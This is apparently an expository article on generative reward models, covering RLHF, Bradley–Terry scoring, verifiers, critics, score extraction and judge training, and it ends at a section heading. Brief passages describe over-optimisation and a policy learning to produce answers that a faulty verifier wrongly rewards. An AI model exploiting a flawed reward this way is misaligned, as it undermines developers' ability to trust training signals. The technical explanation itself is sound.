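# Generative reward models as critics, verifiers and sources of training reward

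## What is a generative reward model, and which roles can it play?

A generative reward model is a language model that evaluates another model's output by producing text, such as a list of faults, a "Yes" or "No", or a mark out of ten. Developers use these models to train chatbots and reasoning systems, to pick the best of several draft answers, and to help people find mistakes. An older kind of reward model reads a response and returns only a number. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into one that follows instructions. Most of the field's vocabulary also comes from RLHF.

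### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but people can read two summaries of the same post and say which is better. RLHF turns these choices into a training signal.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summarising Reddit posts. They began with a model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They sampled summaries from this model and several other sources, put them in pairs, and paid people to choose the better one of each pair. They then used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a post and a summary and predicts what a person would choose. Finally, they trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. The model being trained in this last step is called the *policy*.

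The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the choices to the scores. It gives every response a number r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give 0.73 as well, because only the difference enters. The absolute level of a score therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point (Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries average 0).

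Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree better with people's choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so training changes the weights more when the model gave the person's choice a low probability.

A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Stiennon and colleagues needed a single number, so they replaced this layer with a *scalar reward head*, a small layer with one output and random starting weights. The head computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final representation plus a constant, r = w·h + b, and training on comparisons sets the weights. *Fine-Tuning Language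 Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used the same construction, with people choosing the best of four responses instead of the better of two.

In the last step the policy writes a summary and the reward model scores it once, when it is complete. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the scores are guesses. The full reward therefore subtracts a penalty:

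R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt and y the response, π(y|x) is the probability of y under the current policy, π_start(y|x) is its probability under the model the policy started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely as before and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say it also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It does not rule out over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward still means a better response.

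People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from length, because the policies had learnt to write longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length differences account for about a third of the gap between human feedback and supervised training.

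*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the loop from Reddit posts to general requests. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

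The number measures something narrower than "quality". Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Agreement within such a group is only moderate. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on a subset of the summary comparisons, so the label on roughly one comparison in four depends on who gave it.

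### Other ways to use a judgement

PPO is one of several methods that use scores, and three others come up often enough in work on judges to need definitions here.

*Best-of-N* sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This requires extra computation for every request. Generating sixteen responses takes about sixteen times the computation of generating one, and judging them adds more.

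*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) also samples a group of responses to one prompt, but it uses their scores to change the policy. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, usually divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards, and then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average responses less likely. If four responses earn 4, 6, 9 and 9, the average is 7, so the response that earned 4 gets −3 before the division.

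*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the family of methods that followed DPO as taking gradient steps directly on preference data.

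DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces r(y) with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which surveys call an implicit reward. We can compute this quantity from the policy and the frozen copy. DPO still needs a judge to pick the better response in each pair. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a method called Self-Rewarding, in which a language model evaluates its own responses, turns the results into pairs and trains on them with DPO.

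### What makes a reward model generative

A generative reward model keeps the language model's word-predicting layer, which a scalar reward model replaces with a scalar head. The generative model takes a prompt, a response and an instruction such as "Is this answer correct?", and generates its evaluation as tokens. The final decision ("No", "B is better", "7") is the *verdict*, and any reasoning generated before it is the *rationale*. The rationale may be several paragraphs long or absent. In some systems, the score is the probability of the token "Yes" rather than the token itself.

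The boundary between generative and scalar reward models is not quite sharp. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first defines generative reward models as those whose rewards come solely as text, but then adds a special type for models that write a critique and also return a scalar. One example, CLoud, has a language head for the critique and a reward head for the score. By the definition used here, evaluation through generated tokens, CLoud is a hybrid, while a judge that answers with a single "Yes" is fully generative.

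A general-purpose chatbot with a suitable prompt counts as a generative reward model (papers call this *LLM-as-a-judge*), and so does a model fine-tuned only to evaluate. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, separates the two. It defines a reward model as a trained scoring function, whereas an LLM judge relies on a prompt and is more sensitive to the prompt's wording and to the version of the underlying model. That difference matters for reproducing results, but the distinction is hard to apply to systems such as DeepSeek-GRM, which its developers trained specifically for reward modelling and which writes principles and critiques before it scores.

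*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) collects three criticisms of scalar heads, which give the optimiser the number it needs without generating text. A single number does not explain the judgement. Switching from predicting words to predicting scores can distort what the model learnt in pretraining, which hurts it on unfamiliar inputs. The model's ability to write also goes unused. However, Liu and colleagues note that generative models usually take longer per judgement, a serious drawback when a training run needs millions of them.

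### One wrong date, three uses

A judgement has to get different things right depending on who or what uses it. For example, a response to a question about the Eiffel Tower might read: "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899 and is 330 metres tall." The height is right, but the year should be 1889.

A *critic* writes feedback for a reader, which might be "The completion date is wrong. The tower opened for the 1889 World's Fair, so 1899 is ten years late. The height is correct." A person can use this to decide whether to trust the answer, and the policy can use it to write a better one. Most of the feedback's value comes from correctly locating the error. Feedback that contained only "this answer contains an error" would be true but nearly useless, and feedback that wrongly called the height incorrect would make the answer worse if the policy followed it.

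A *verifier* decides whether a response is correct, and another part of the system acts on that decision. If the response is incorrect, a selector chooses another draft, or a gate keeps the response from reaching the user or the training set. The verdict on the whole response here is "incorrect". Judged claim by claim, the year is "incorrect" and the height is "correct", which is more useful to a system that can repair single claims. The verdict depends on the source the verifier checks against. A new antenna raised the tower from 324 to 330 metres in March 2022, so a verifier using an encyclopaedia from before then would reject the correct height too.

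As a *source of reward*, the judge has to give a number, because an optimiser cannot use prose. Suppose the judge scores the response 4 out of 10 in the GRPO group above, where the average was 7. The update then makes the whole response less likely, including the correct height, because the score doesn't show that only the year was wrong. Over many samples, the policy may still learn the difference, since responses with both the right height and the right year earn more. But it never receives the rationale that identified the wrong year. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists this among the mismatches in current practice, in which developers collect rich feedback and then reduce it to a scalar or a preference.

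| Role | Output | Consumer | Standard of truth | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Text that names faults, often with a correction | A person, or the policy when it revises | Whether the fault is really there and matters | Invents a fault, or misses the serious one |
| Verifier | A verdict on a response, a step or a claim | A selector or a gate | A reference answer, source document, proof or test result | Accepts a fluent wrong answer, or rejects a right one in unexpected form |
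| Source of reward | A number for each response | An optimiser such as PPO or GRPO | Human preference or a rubric, and in the end whether the policy improves | Pays for something that merely accompanies quality, such as length |

The roles differ more in the column on truth than in the column on output. A preference does not establish which response is true. Suppose the rival response is just "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889." An annotator who does not know the date may well prefer the longer answer for its extra detail, and Bradley–Terry training would then raise the score of that false answer. Preferences can still be some guide to truth. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Labelers on those tasks have the source on the screen, so we should not expect the same improvement on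 questions they would have to look up.

One model can fill all three roles, even in a single pass. It writes a critique that ends with a verdict, and a script converts the verdict into a reward, such as 0 for "incorrect". Pipelines also combine roles. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model receives its first answer with written feedback and produces several revisions. A scoring function then rates how well each revision incorporates the feedback, and the best ones become training data. In a toy test where the feedback asked the model to remove offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, and a version with about 350 million parameters succeeded 1.0% of the time. So unlike a score, even a good critique can be useless if the model that receives it is too weak to act on it.

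*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* roughly measures how much text adds to a bare choice, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators gave a preference, a score and written comments for the same pairs of responses. One annotator's choice held most of the information needed to recover the majority's preference. Scores and comments added little, though the comparison is a little unfair to the comments because the annotator's choice is itself part of that majority. For recovering how strongly an annotator felt, the comments added about 0.89 bits beyond the direction of the choice. Shuffling the comments among annotators reduced this gain to about zero. These results fit the division by consumer, since a system that only has to know which of two answers won can discard most of the text, but a reader who wants to know by how much, or why, needs it.

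### The other thing called a critic

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has long had a different meaning, and some papers use both. The critic in an actor–critic method is the *value function*, a network that estimates the reward still to come from an unfinished response. PPO uses this estimate as a baseline: if the final reward is higher than the estimate at some point in the text, the tokens from that point on get credit.

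On the Eiffel Tower sentence, a good value function would give a middling estimate after "was completed in" and a lower one after "1899". It outputs only these numbers, without an explanation, and only the training algorithm uses them. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate Transformer as large as the policy for their value function and initialized it with the reward model's weights, which makes the two easy to confuse. The reward model rates a finished summary, while the value function predicts that rating from a partial one. GRPO has no value function because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline. From here on, "critic" means only a model that writes what is wrong, and the network that predicts the rating is called the "value function".

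### How surveys divide the field

Anyone who reads more than one survey of reward models will find the same systems under different headings. Guan and colleagues, who call every source of evaluation a verifier, sort by four properties:

- the form of the result (binary, score, ranking or text, in rising order of information)
- the granularity (a token, a step of reasoning or the whole response)
- the source (a program or a model)
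- the need for extra training

The last of these is less reliable than it looks. They write that some verifiers are existing models that need no special training, but their overview table lists language models as needing it.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by classifying reward models by how they produce a reward. A discriminative model uses a reward head, a generative model generates text, and an implicit reward is derived from a policy's own probabilities, as in DPO. The survey then divides reward models by granularity into *outcome reward models*, which rate a complete solution, and *process reward models*, which rate each step. Liu and colleagues also classify by granularity, and they add a distinction between pointwise judging (scoring a single response) and pairwise judging (choosing the better of two). Pan and colleagues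 use architecture, granularity and what they call reward semantics, meaning what a step's score is supposed to express, such as that the step is correct or that it is likely to lead to a correct answer.

The schemes classify DPO's implicit reward differently. Zhong and colleagues treat it as a separate type. Liu and colleagues treat it as a subtype of the discriminative model because its output is a scalar. Pan and colleagues place it under reward semantics, as a form of reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. None of these classifications is wrong, because each scheme sorts reward models by a different question a builder might have (what to train, how finely it scores, what the score means). The answers are largely independent of one another. For example, a judge that marks every step of a proof with a written comment is generative, model-based and process-level.

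None of these divisions settles what "verifier" means. Liu and colleagues write that reward models are "often referred to as *verifier models*". Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, list "Reward model/verifier" as one entry in their table of symbols and the value model as another. They write that a verifier typically attaches a critique to its judgement, but a few pages later they describe a separate critic that works with a generator and a refiner. Guan and colleagues describe RLHF as a process that employs a reward model as the verifier, even though that model predicts which answer a labeler would like and does not verify anything. Usage also differs for rule-based checkers. Guan and colleagues count a unit test, a small program that checks whether code runs as it should, as a verifier. Liu and colleagues keep such checkers separate from reward models,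 which in their survey are always learnt.

The narrower usage is more helpful, and the following sections keep to it. A *verifier* is a model or program that decides whether something is correct. A *reward model* supplies the number that training maximises, whatever that number measures. *Judge* is the neutral word for any language model that evaluates, used when its role makes no difference. A verifier becomes a reward model when an optimiser uses its verdicts, and the distinction matters because the same mistake then has different consequences. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one kind of bad answer, which the policy writes once in a thousand tries. Used as a filter, the verifier lets through one bad answer in a thousand, but when it supplies the reward, training reinforces every such answer and the policy learns to write more of them.

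## How does a written judgement become a score, and how does that differ from a scalar head?

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both need a number for each response, and developers can get one from a generative reward model in several ways. Even with the same underlying model, the choice of method affects how often responses tie and how reliable the judge's confidence is.

### The probability of "Yes"

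Before a language model generates a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If its input is a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", one of those probabilities belongs to "Yes", and a program can take it as the score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write this direct score as

r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I),

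where x is the problem, y the solution and I the question.

The probability keeps information that the printed verdict loses. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.55 for one solution and 0.95 for another. "Yes" is the more likely verdict for both, so they tie if only the printed verdict is used. If nine of sixteen solutions get a "Yes", a Best-of-16 selector has to pick among the nine at random. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls the printed verdict a one-bit degradation of the probability and leaves it out of its main comparisons.

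Developers also have to decide which tokens count as "Yes", since "yes" with a small letter is usually a separate token. *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict and then normalises:

p(YES) = P_yes / (P_yes + P_no).

If "Yes" has probability 0.60, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.20, and unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.10, the score is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. A developer who uses a commercial service may not see all of these probabilities, because at least one such service returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

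With one token for each verdict, the normalised score is mathematically very close to a scalar reward head. The word-predicting layer computes a weighted sum of the final representation h for every token, and the formula above simplifies to

p(YES) = sigmoid((w_Yes − w_No)·h + b_Yes − b_No).

This has the same form as a scalar head, w·h + b, passed through a sigmoid. But pretraining has already shaped w_Yes and w_No, while a scalar head usually starts from random weights.

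We should therefore expect little gain from swapping one for the other, and Zhang and colleagues found little. Their main baseline was a *discriminative verifier*, a language model fine-tuned to output a single number, its estimate of the probability that a solution is correct. The direct "Yes" score did about as well as this baseline or slightly better. The gains were larger when the verifier wrote a rationale first.

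### A rationale, then the probability

In this version the model receives the instruction "Let's verify step by step", writes a rationale v, and only then reaches the question. The score is

r_rationale(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I_step, v, I), with v sampled from p(· | x, y, I_step),

where I_step is the instruction. The score now depends partly on luck, because another sample may contain a different argument and lead to a different probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K rationales and average:

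r_K(x, y) = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, I_step, v_i, I), summed over i = 1, …, K.

Suppose a solution is wrong and the verifier writes three rationales. Two find the error and lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. The third overlooks it and leads to 0.97. The average is about 0.35. With a single rationale, the solution would have had a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.97 and beating most of the correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues call this procedure majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting verdicts. They use 32 rationales unless they state otherwise.

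One test problem in the 2025 conference version of *Generative Verifiers* concerns Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for bundling the two. The bundle costs $16, so he pays $26 and saves $34. The proposed solution used $10 as the price of both services together, so it priced the bundle at $8 and answered $42. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, and the generative verifier scored it 0.0015. The generative verifier's rationale recalculates the price of the bundle, which reveals that the solution left out $8.

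In another, less clear-cut example, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours to find the share of her time a songwriter spent editing, and gets 12% instead of 20%. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.84 and the generative verifier scored it 0.25. If the individual probabilities were all near 0 or 1, about eight of the 32 rationales missed the mistake. Zhang and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate their method, so we can't infer from them how often it catches such errors.

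### How large were the gains?

The aggregate results come from Best-of-N, in which a verifier chooses one of N generated solutions. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 16 solutions to each test problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the generative verifier, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same kind of verifier chose from 32 solutions and raised the share from 28% to 44.6%, although it had trained only on grade-school problems.

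These gains are measured against taking a single answer from the generator. Any competent verifier achieves some of them, so they greatly overstate the generative verifier's advantage over a discriminative one. Results on the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, distinguish the benefit of using any verifier from the added benefit of using a generative one. Both verifiers had again trained only on grade-school problems.

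| MMLU subject | Single answer | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

On elementary mathematics, the discriminative verifier alone accounts for 10.5 of the 11 points. The rationales add more on harder subjects, up to 3.5 points.

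The project page for *Generative Verifiers* instead reports the improvement over the discriminative verifier as a share of the gap between that verifier and a perfect selector, which ranges from 16% to 40% depending on the task. These percentages can correspond to small gains in the number of problems solved. For example, if a discriminative verifier reached 90% and a perfect selector 95%, closing 40% of the gap would mean solving another 2% of the problems.

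Zhang and colleagues also report that the generative verifier matched the discriminative verifier's Best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions on MATH and 1.2 times fewer on GSM8K. Needing fewer solutions does not mean using less computation, because the generative verifier writes 32 rationales for each one. On MATH, five solutions and their rationales make 165 generated texts, compared with 32 for the discriminative method. The difference in computation is smaller than these counts suggest, because the rationales come from a smaller model than the solutions. Fewer than 32 rationales may also be enough, since even one per solution beat the discriminative verifier on college mathematics.

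The verifier's training mattered too. A prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, also with 32 rationales per solution, did worse than the smaller Gemma models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for verification.

### A grade parsed from the text

Many questions have no single correct answer, so a judge may give a grade instead of a "Yes". *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5". A short script then extracts the 3 as the score. This works with any chatbot, even one that exposes only its text, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

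The parsed grade has the same weakness as the printed "Yes". Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and gives response B a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the expected score, or probability-weighted mean, is 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two different score distributions can share a most likely grade and still have different expected scores.

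*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely judgement with the probability-weighted mean for four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two sets of response pairs with known preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o graded responses from 1 to 9 without a rationale, its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0% with the most likely grade and 88.0% with the mean. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%.

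Ties account for much of the difference. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama's tied on 35%. On those pairs, the mean grade was higher for the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the probabilities contained information about which response was better that was lost in the parsed grade. Using a finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. With grades from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20%, while Llama's fell to 24%.

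Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, similarly find that scoring from the probabilities usually beats taking the decoded grade. They also find that the best range for the scale varies with the judge and the dataset, so a developer cannot assume that a range from another experiment will work best.

### A pairwise verdict

A judge that sees two responses together can write "Response 1 is better than Response 2". The order of the responses can sway its answer, so Wang and colleagues ask twice, with the responses swapped, and average the two results. Averaging probabilities instead of verdicts preserves how strongly the judge favoured each response. If the judge gives A a 0.9 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the verdicts are one for A and one for B, which cancel, but the average probability is 0.65, which favours A.

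The strongest judge, GPT-4o, did better when it saw both responses together. On RewardBench it reached 90.5% accuracy by naming the better response and 88.0% by grading each one separately, both with the mean and no rationale. The smaller models often did better with separate grades. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B, a model fine-tuned for evaluation, reached 81.6% with separate grades and no rationale. Its pairwise verdicts were right 75.4% of the time after a rationale and 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing.

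A pairwise verdict compares two responses without scoring either one. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 judgements, against 16 for pointwise grading. A knockout tournament finds a winner with fewer judgements, but reinforcement learning still needs a rule for turning wins into a reward for every response.

### A critique, then a scalar head

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, introduced CLoud, the hybrid with a language head and a reward head. It first samples a critique c of response y. It then processes the prompt, the response and the critique together, and the reward head returns

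r(x, y, c) = w·h(x, y, c) + b

in the simplest case of a linear head. The only change from an ordinary reward model is that h now also depends on the critique. The reward head still learns from preferences through the Bradley–Terry loss.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat a reward model without critiques by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter base model and by 5.84 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. Its gains in Best-of-16 win rate were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores helped little, raising accuracy on reasoning tasks by at most 0.70 and 0.49 points.

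Some of CLoud's advantage may come from a larger model's knowledge rather than from writing critiques. CLoud learnt to write critiques from examples by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a far larger model, and the reward model without critiques never had access to these examples. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove this dependence in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their system, Critic-RM, generates its own critiques, filters them, and then trains on critique writing and reward prediction together. They report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and LLM judges, which suggests that critiques help even without a stronger teacher.

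Zhang and colleagues object to the hybrid design for a different reason. They argue that a separate head prevents the model from learning to solve problems and to verify solutions with a single objective. Learning both this way improved verification in their experiments. However, a developer with preference data and an existing RLHF pipeline can use a hybrid with few changes, because it outputs the kind of number the pipeline already uses.

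### Why a long rationale pushes the verdict towards 0 or 1

After a model writes a rationale, the probability it assigns to "Yes" is usually close to 0 or 1, because language models learn from text in which conclusions mostly agree with the reasoning before them. Once a rationale contains "Step 3 is incorrect", a final "Yes" would contradict it, so the model assigns almost all the probability to "No". A longer rationale is more likely to contain such a sentence. Fine-tuning strengthens the effect if the rationale and verdict agree in every training example.

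The uncertainty does not go away. It moves from the verdict to the choice of rationale. Suppose 70% of the rationales that a judge might write approve a solution and lead to a "Yes" probability of 0.98, while the other 30% object and lead to 0.03. The whole procedure then ends in "Yes" with probability

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.03 ≈ 0.70.

Each sampled rationale gives a score of either 0.98 or 0.03. Averaging the scores of many rationales estimates the 0.70, so averaging helps to rank responses as well as to correct mistakes.

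Wang and colleagues found that a judge's grade distribution was narrower with a rationale in every setting they report. When GPT-4o graded single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its grade distribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 with one. When the distribution is narrow, its mean adds little to the most likely grade. Removing the rationale raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when the score was the mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% when it was the most likely grade.

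The findings of Wang and colleagues are the most serious qualification of the 2024 results. When judges gave scores and Wang and colleagues took the mean, judges without a rationale did better in 30 of 40 cases. Differences in setup could explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifiers to check mathematics and averaged over 32 rationales. Wang and colleagues prompted existing judges for one brief explanation, and many of their comparisons depended on preference rather than a checkable answer. A developer limited to one short rationale from an untrained judge should test whether it helps at all.

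### Comparison with a scalar head

The table compares a scalar head with the two main forms of generative scoring. Hybrids such as CLoud produce a readable rationale and need about as much compute as a judge that writes one, but the scalar head sets the scale of their scores.

| | Scalar head | "Yes" probability without a rationale | Score after a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per judgement | One pass over prompt and response | One pass over prompt and response | One pass, plus every token of every rationale |
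| Calibration | No absolute meaning under Bradley–Terry; a probability if trained on correct/incorrect labels | A probability, possibly overconfident | Close to 0 or 1 after one rationale, more graded after averaging |
| Granularity and ties | Continuous, ties very rare | Continuous, ties very rare | Continuous from probabilities, frequent ties from parsed grades |
| Use of extra computation | Repeating the judgement gives the same score | Repeating the judgement gives the same score | More rationales can improve the average |
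| Change of criteria | New training data | A new prompt, if the judge can follow it | A new prompt, if the judge can follow it |
| Readability | A number | A number | Text that a person can check |

A judge that writes rationales can require far more computation than a scalar head. If a problem and its solution total 300 tokens, a scalar head needs one pass over them, which the hardware can process in parallel. A judge that writes 32 rationales of 300 tokens each generates another 9,600 tokens, and it has to produce the tokens within each rationale one after another.

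A score is calibrated if it matches a frequency, so that about 80% of the solutions that get 0.8 should be correct. A scalar score from the Bradley–Terry model can't be read this way for a single response. A discriminative verifier's score can, though it may be very wrong in a particular case, as with the 0.999 for Tim's cable bill. The calibration of a generative score depends on how the program reads it from the judge's output. Wang and colleagues measured the squared error between a judge's preference and the average human judgement on MT-Bench. For the same judge, GPT-4o without a rationale, the error was 0.145 with the most likely grade and 0.097 with the mean.

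The clearest practical advantage of a generative judge is that a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt. A developer who wants shorter answers can add "penalise responses longer than 100 words" to the instructions and run the judge again the same day. A scalar head's criteria are fixed in its weights, so the same change requires new comparisons and new training. However, Ankner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that prompted judges generally did worse than ordinary reward models at predicting which response people prefer. Fine-tuning can close that gap, but a model fine-tuned on a single yes/no question may respond less well to new instructions.

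### Does the rationale cause the verdict?

The rationale must influence the verdict in a narrow sense, since the model computes the verdict's probability from all the tokens before it. But readers usually want to know whether the verdict is "No" because of the error that the rationale describes. The model might instead have arrived at "No" from the response alone and written a plausible explanation before stating it.

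Several experiments show that the written text affects the score. In one, Ankner and colleagues trained a version of CLoud's reward head on the larger model's critiques, then ran it on critiques that CLoud wrote itself. Accuracy dropped significantly, and the Best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. If the head had ignored the critiques, changing their source would not have lowered its performance.

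*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested reward models with critiques from different language models. Without critiques, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B chose the better response in 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Its accuracy rose to 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and fell to 43.1% with critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat. A reward model built on a larger base model, with 35 billion parameters, improved slightly with the LLaMA2-7B-Chat critiques, from 71.8% to 73.9%. A strong scorer may be able to give little weight to a bad critique, but its score would then depend less on the written text.

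A right verdict can also follow a partly wrong rationale. In the songwriter example, one rationale marked the total of 7.5 hours as incorrect, then calculated the same total. It still identified the real mistake and ended with the right "No". When Zhang and colleagues collected rationales for training, many that reached the right verdict were poor, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time.

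For this reason, some recent work grades the critique separately from the verdict. *EnGRICH* (2026) discards the verdict and splits the critique into individual claims to match them with the reasons people gave, so a critique that says only "B is better" is left with no claims. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the share of a critique's points that match a human critique (precision) and the share of the human points that the model's critique covers (recall), then combines the two with a harmonic mean. If a judge makes four points, two of them match, and the human critique made five, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.40 and the combined score is 0.44. A high score means that the judge's reasons match people's reasons, but it does not establish that those reasons produced the verdict.

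A more direct test would keep the response fixed, edit the sentence of the rationale that appears to decide the verdict, and measure the verdict's probability again. If changing "Step 3 is incorrect" to "Step 3 is correct" left the probability of "Yes" near 0, that sentence could not have decided the verdict.

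## How is a language model trained to judge?

The easiest way to make a judge is to give an ordinary chatbot a suitable prompt. The other methods train the same kind of model on responses for which the better choice is already known. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, compared several of these methods on one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results show fairly directly what each one adds.

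### Prompting an untrained judge

On pairs from UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses to general requests, the untrained model picked the better response 52.25% of the time when it had to answer at once, barely better than chance. It reached 67.75% when it wrote a rationale first and the majority verdict of 32 samples decided the answer. Voting probably explains only a small part of the gain, since Mahan and colleagues found elsewhere that it added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback.

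A developer can also ask the judge to write down its criteria before applying them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a difficult subset of RewardBench in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%, but the smaller Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. When they kept only criteria that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for Gemma. A deployed judge could not use this filter, because it requires knowing the right verdicts in advance. The results still suggest that the choice of criteria matters and that a prompt alone does not reliably produce good ones.

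### Supervised training on verdicts

The simplest training recipe shows the model a prompt x, two responses and the correct verdict I ("A" or "B"), and minimises

loss = −log p(I | x, y₁, y₂).

The training target is a single verdict token with no rationale, so this is ordinary next-token training. The trained model reached about 73–74% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the same as a Bradley–Terry reward model with a scalar head. This agrees with the earlier finding that a direct verdict and a scalar head perform similarly.

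The two differed more on unfamiliar data. Mahan and colleagues also trained judges on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, and tested them on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, which come from a different source.

| Judge | Held-out UltraInteract | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with rationales | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, scalar head | about 94% | below 50% |
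| Trained on verdicts only | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Trained on right and wrong rationales | 90.2% | 87.2% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model much better at judging UltraInteract problems but worse at judging other reasoning problems. The Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance on those other problems. Broader training data greatly reduced this problem. After training on UltraFeedback, the verdict-only judge scored 78.9% on RewardBench overall, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge.

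### Keeping the rationales that reach the right verdict

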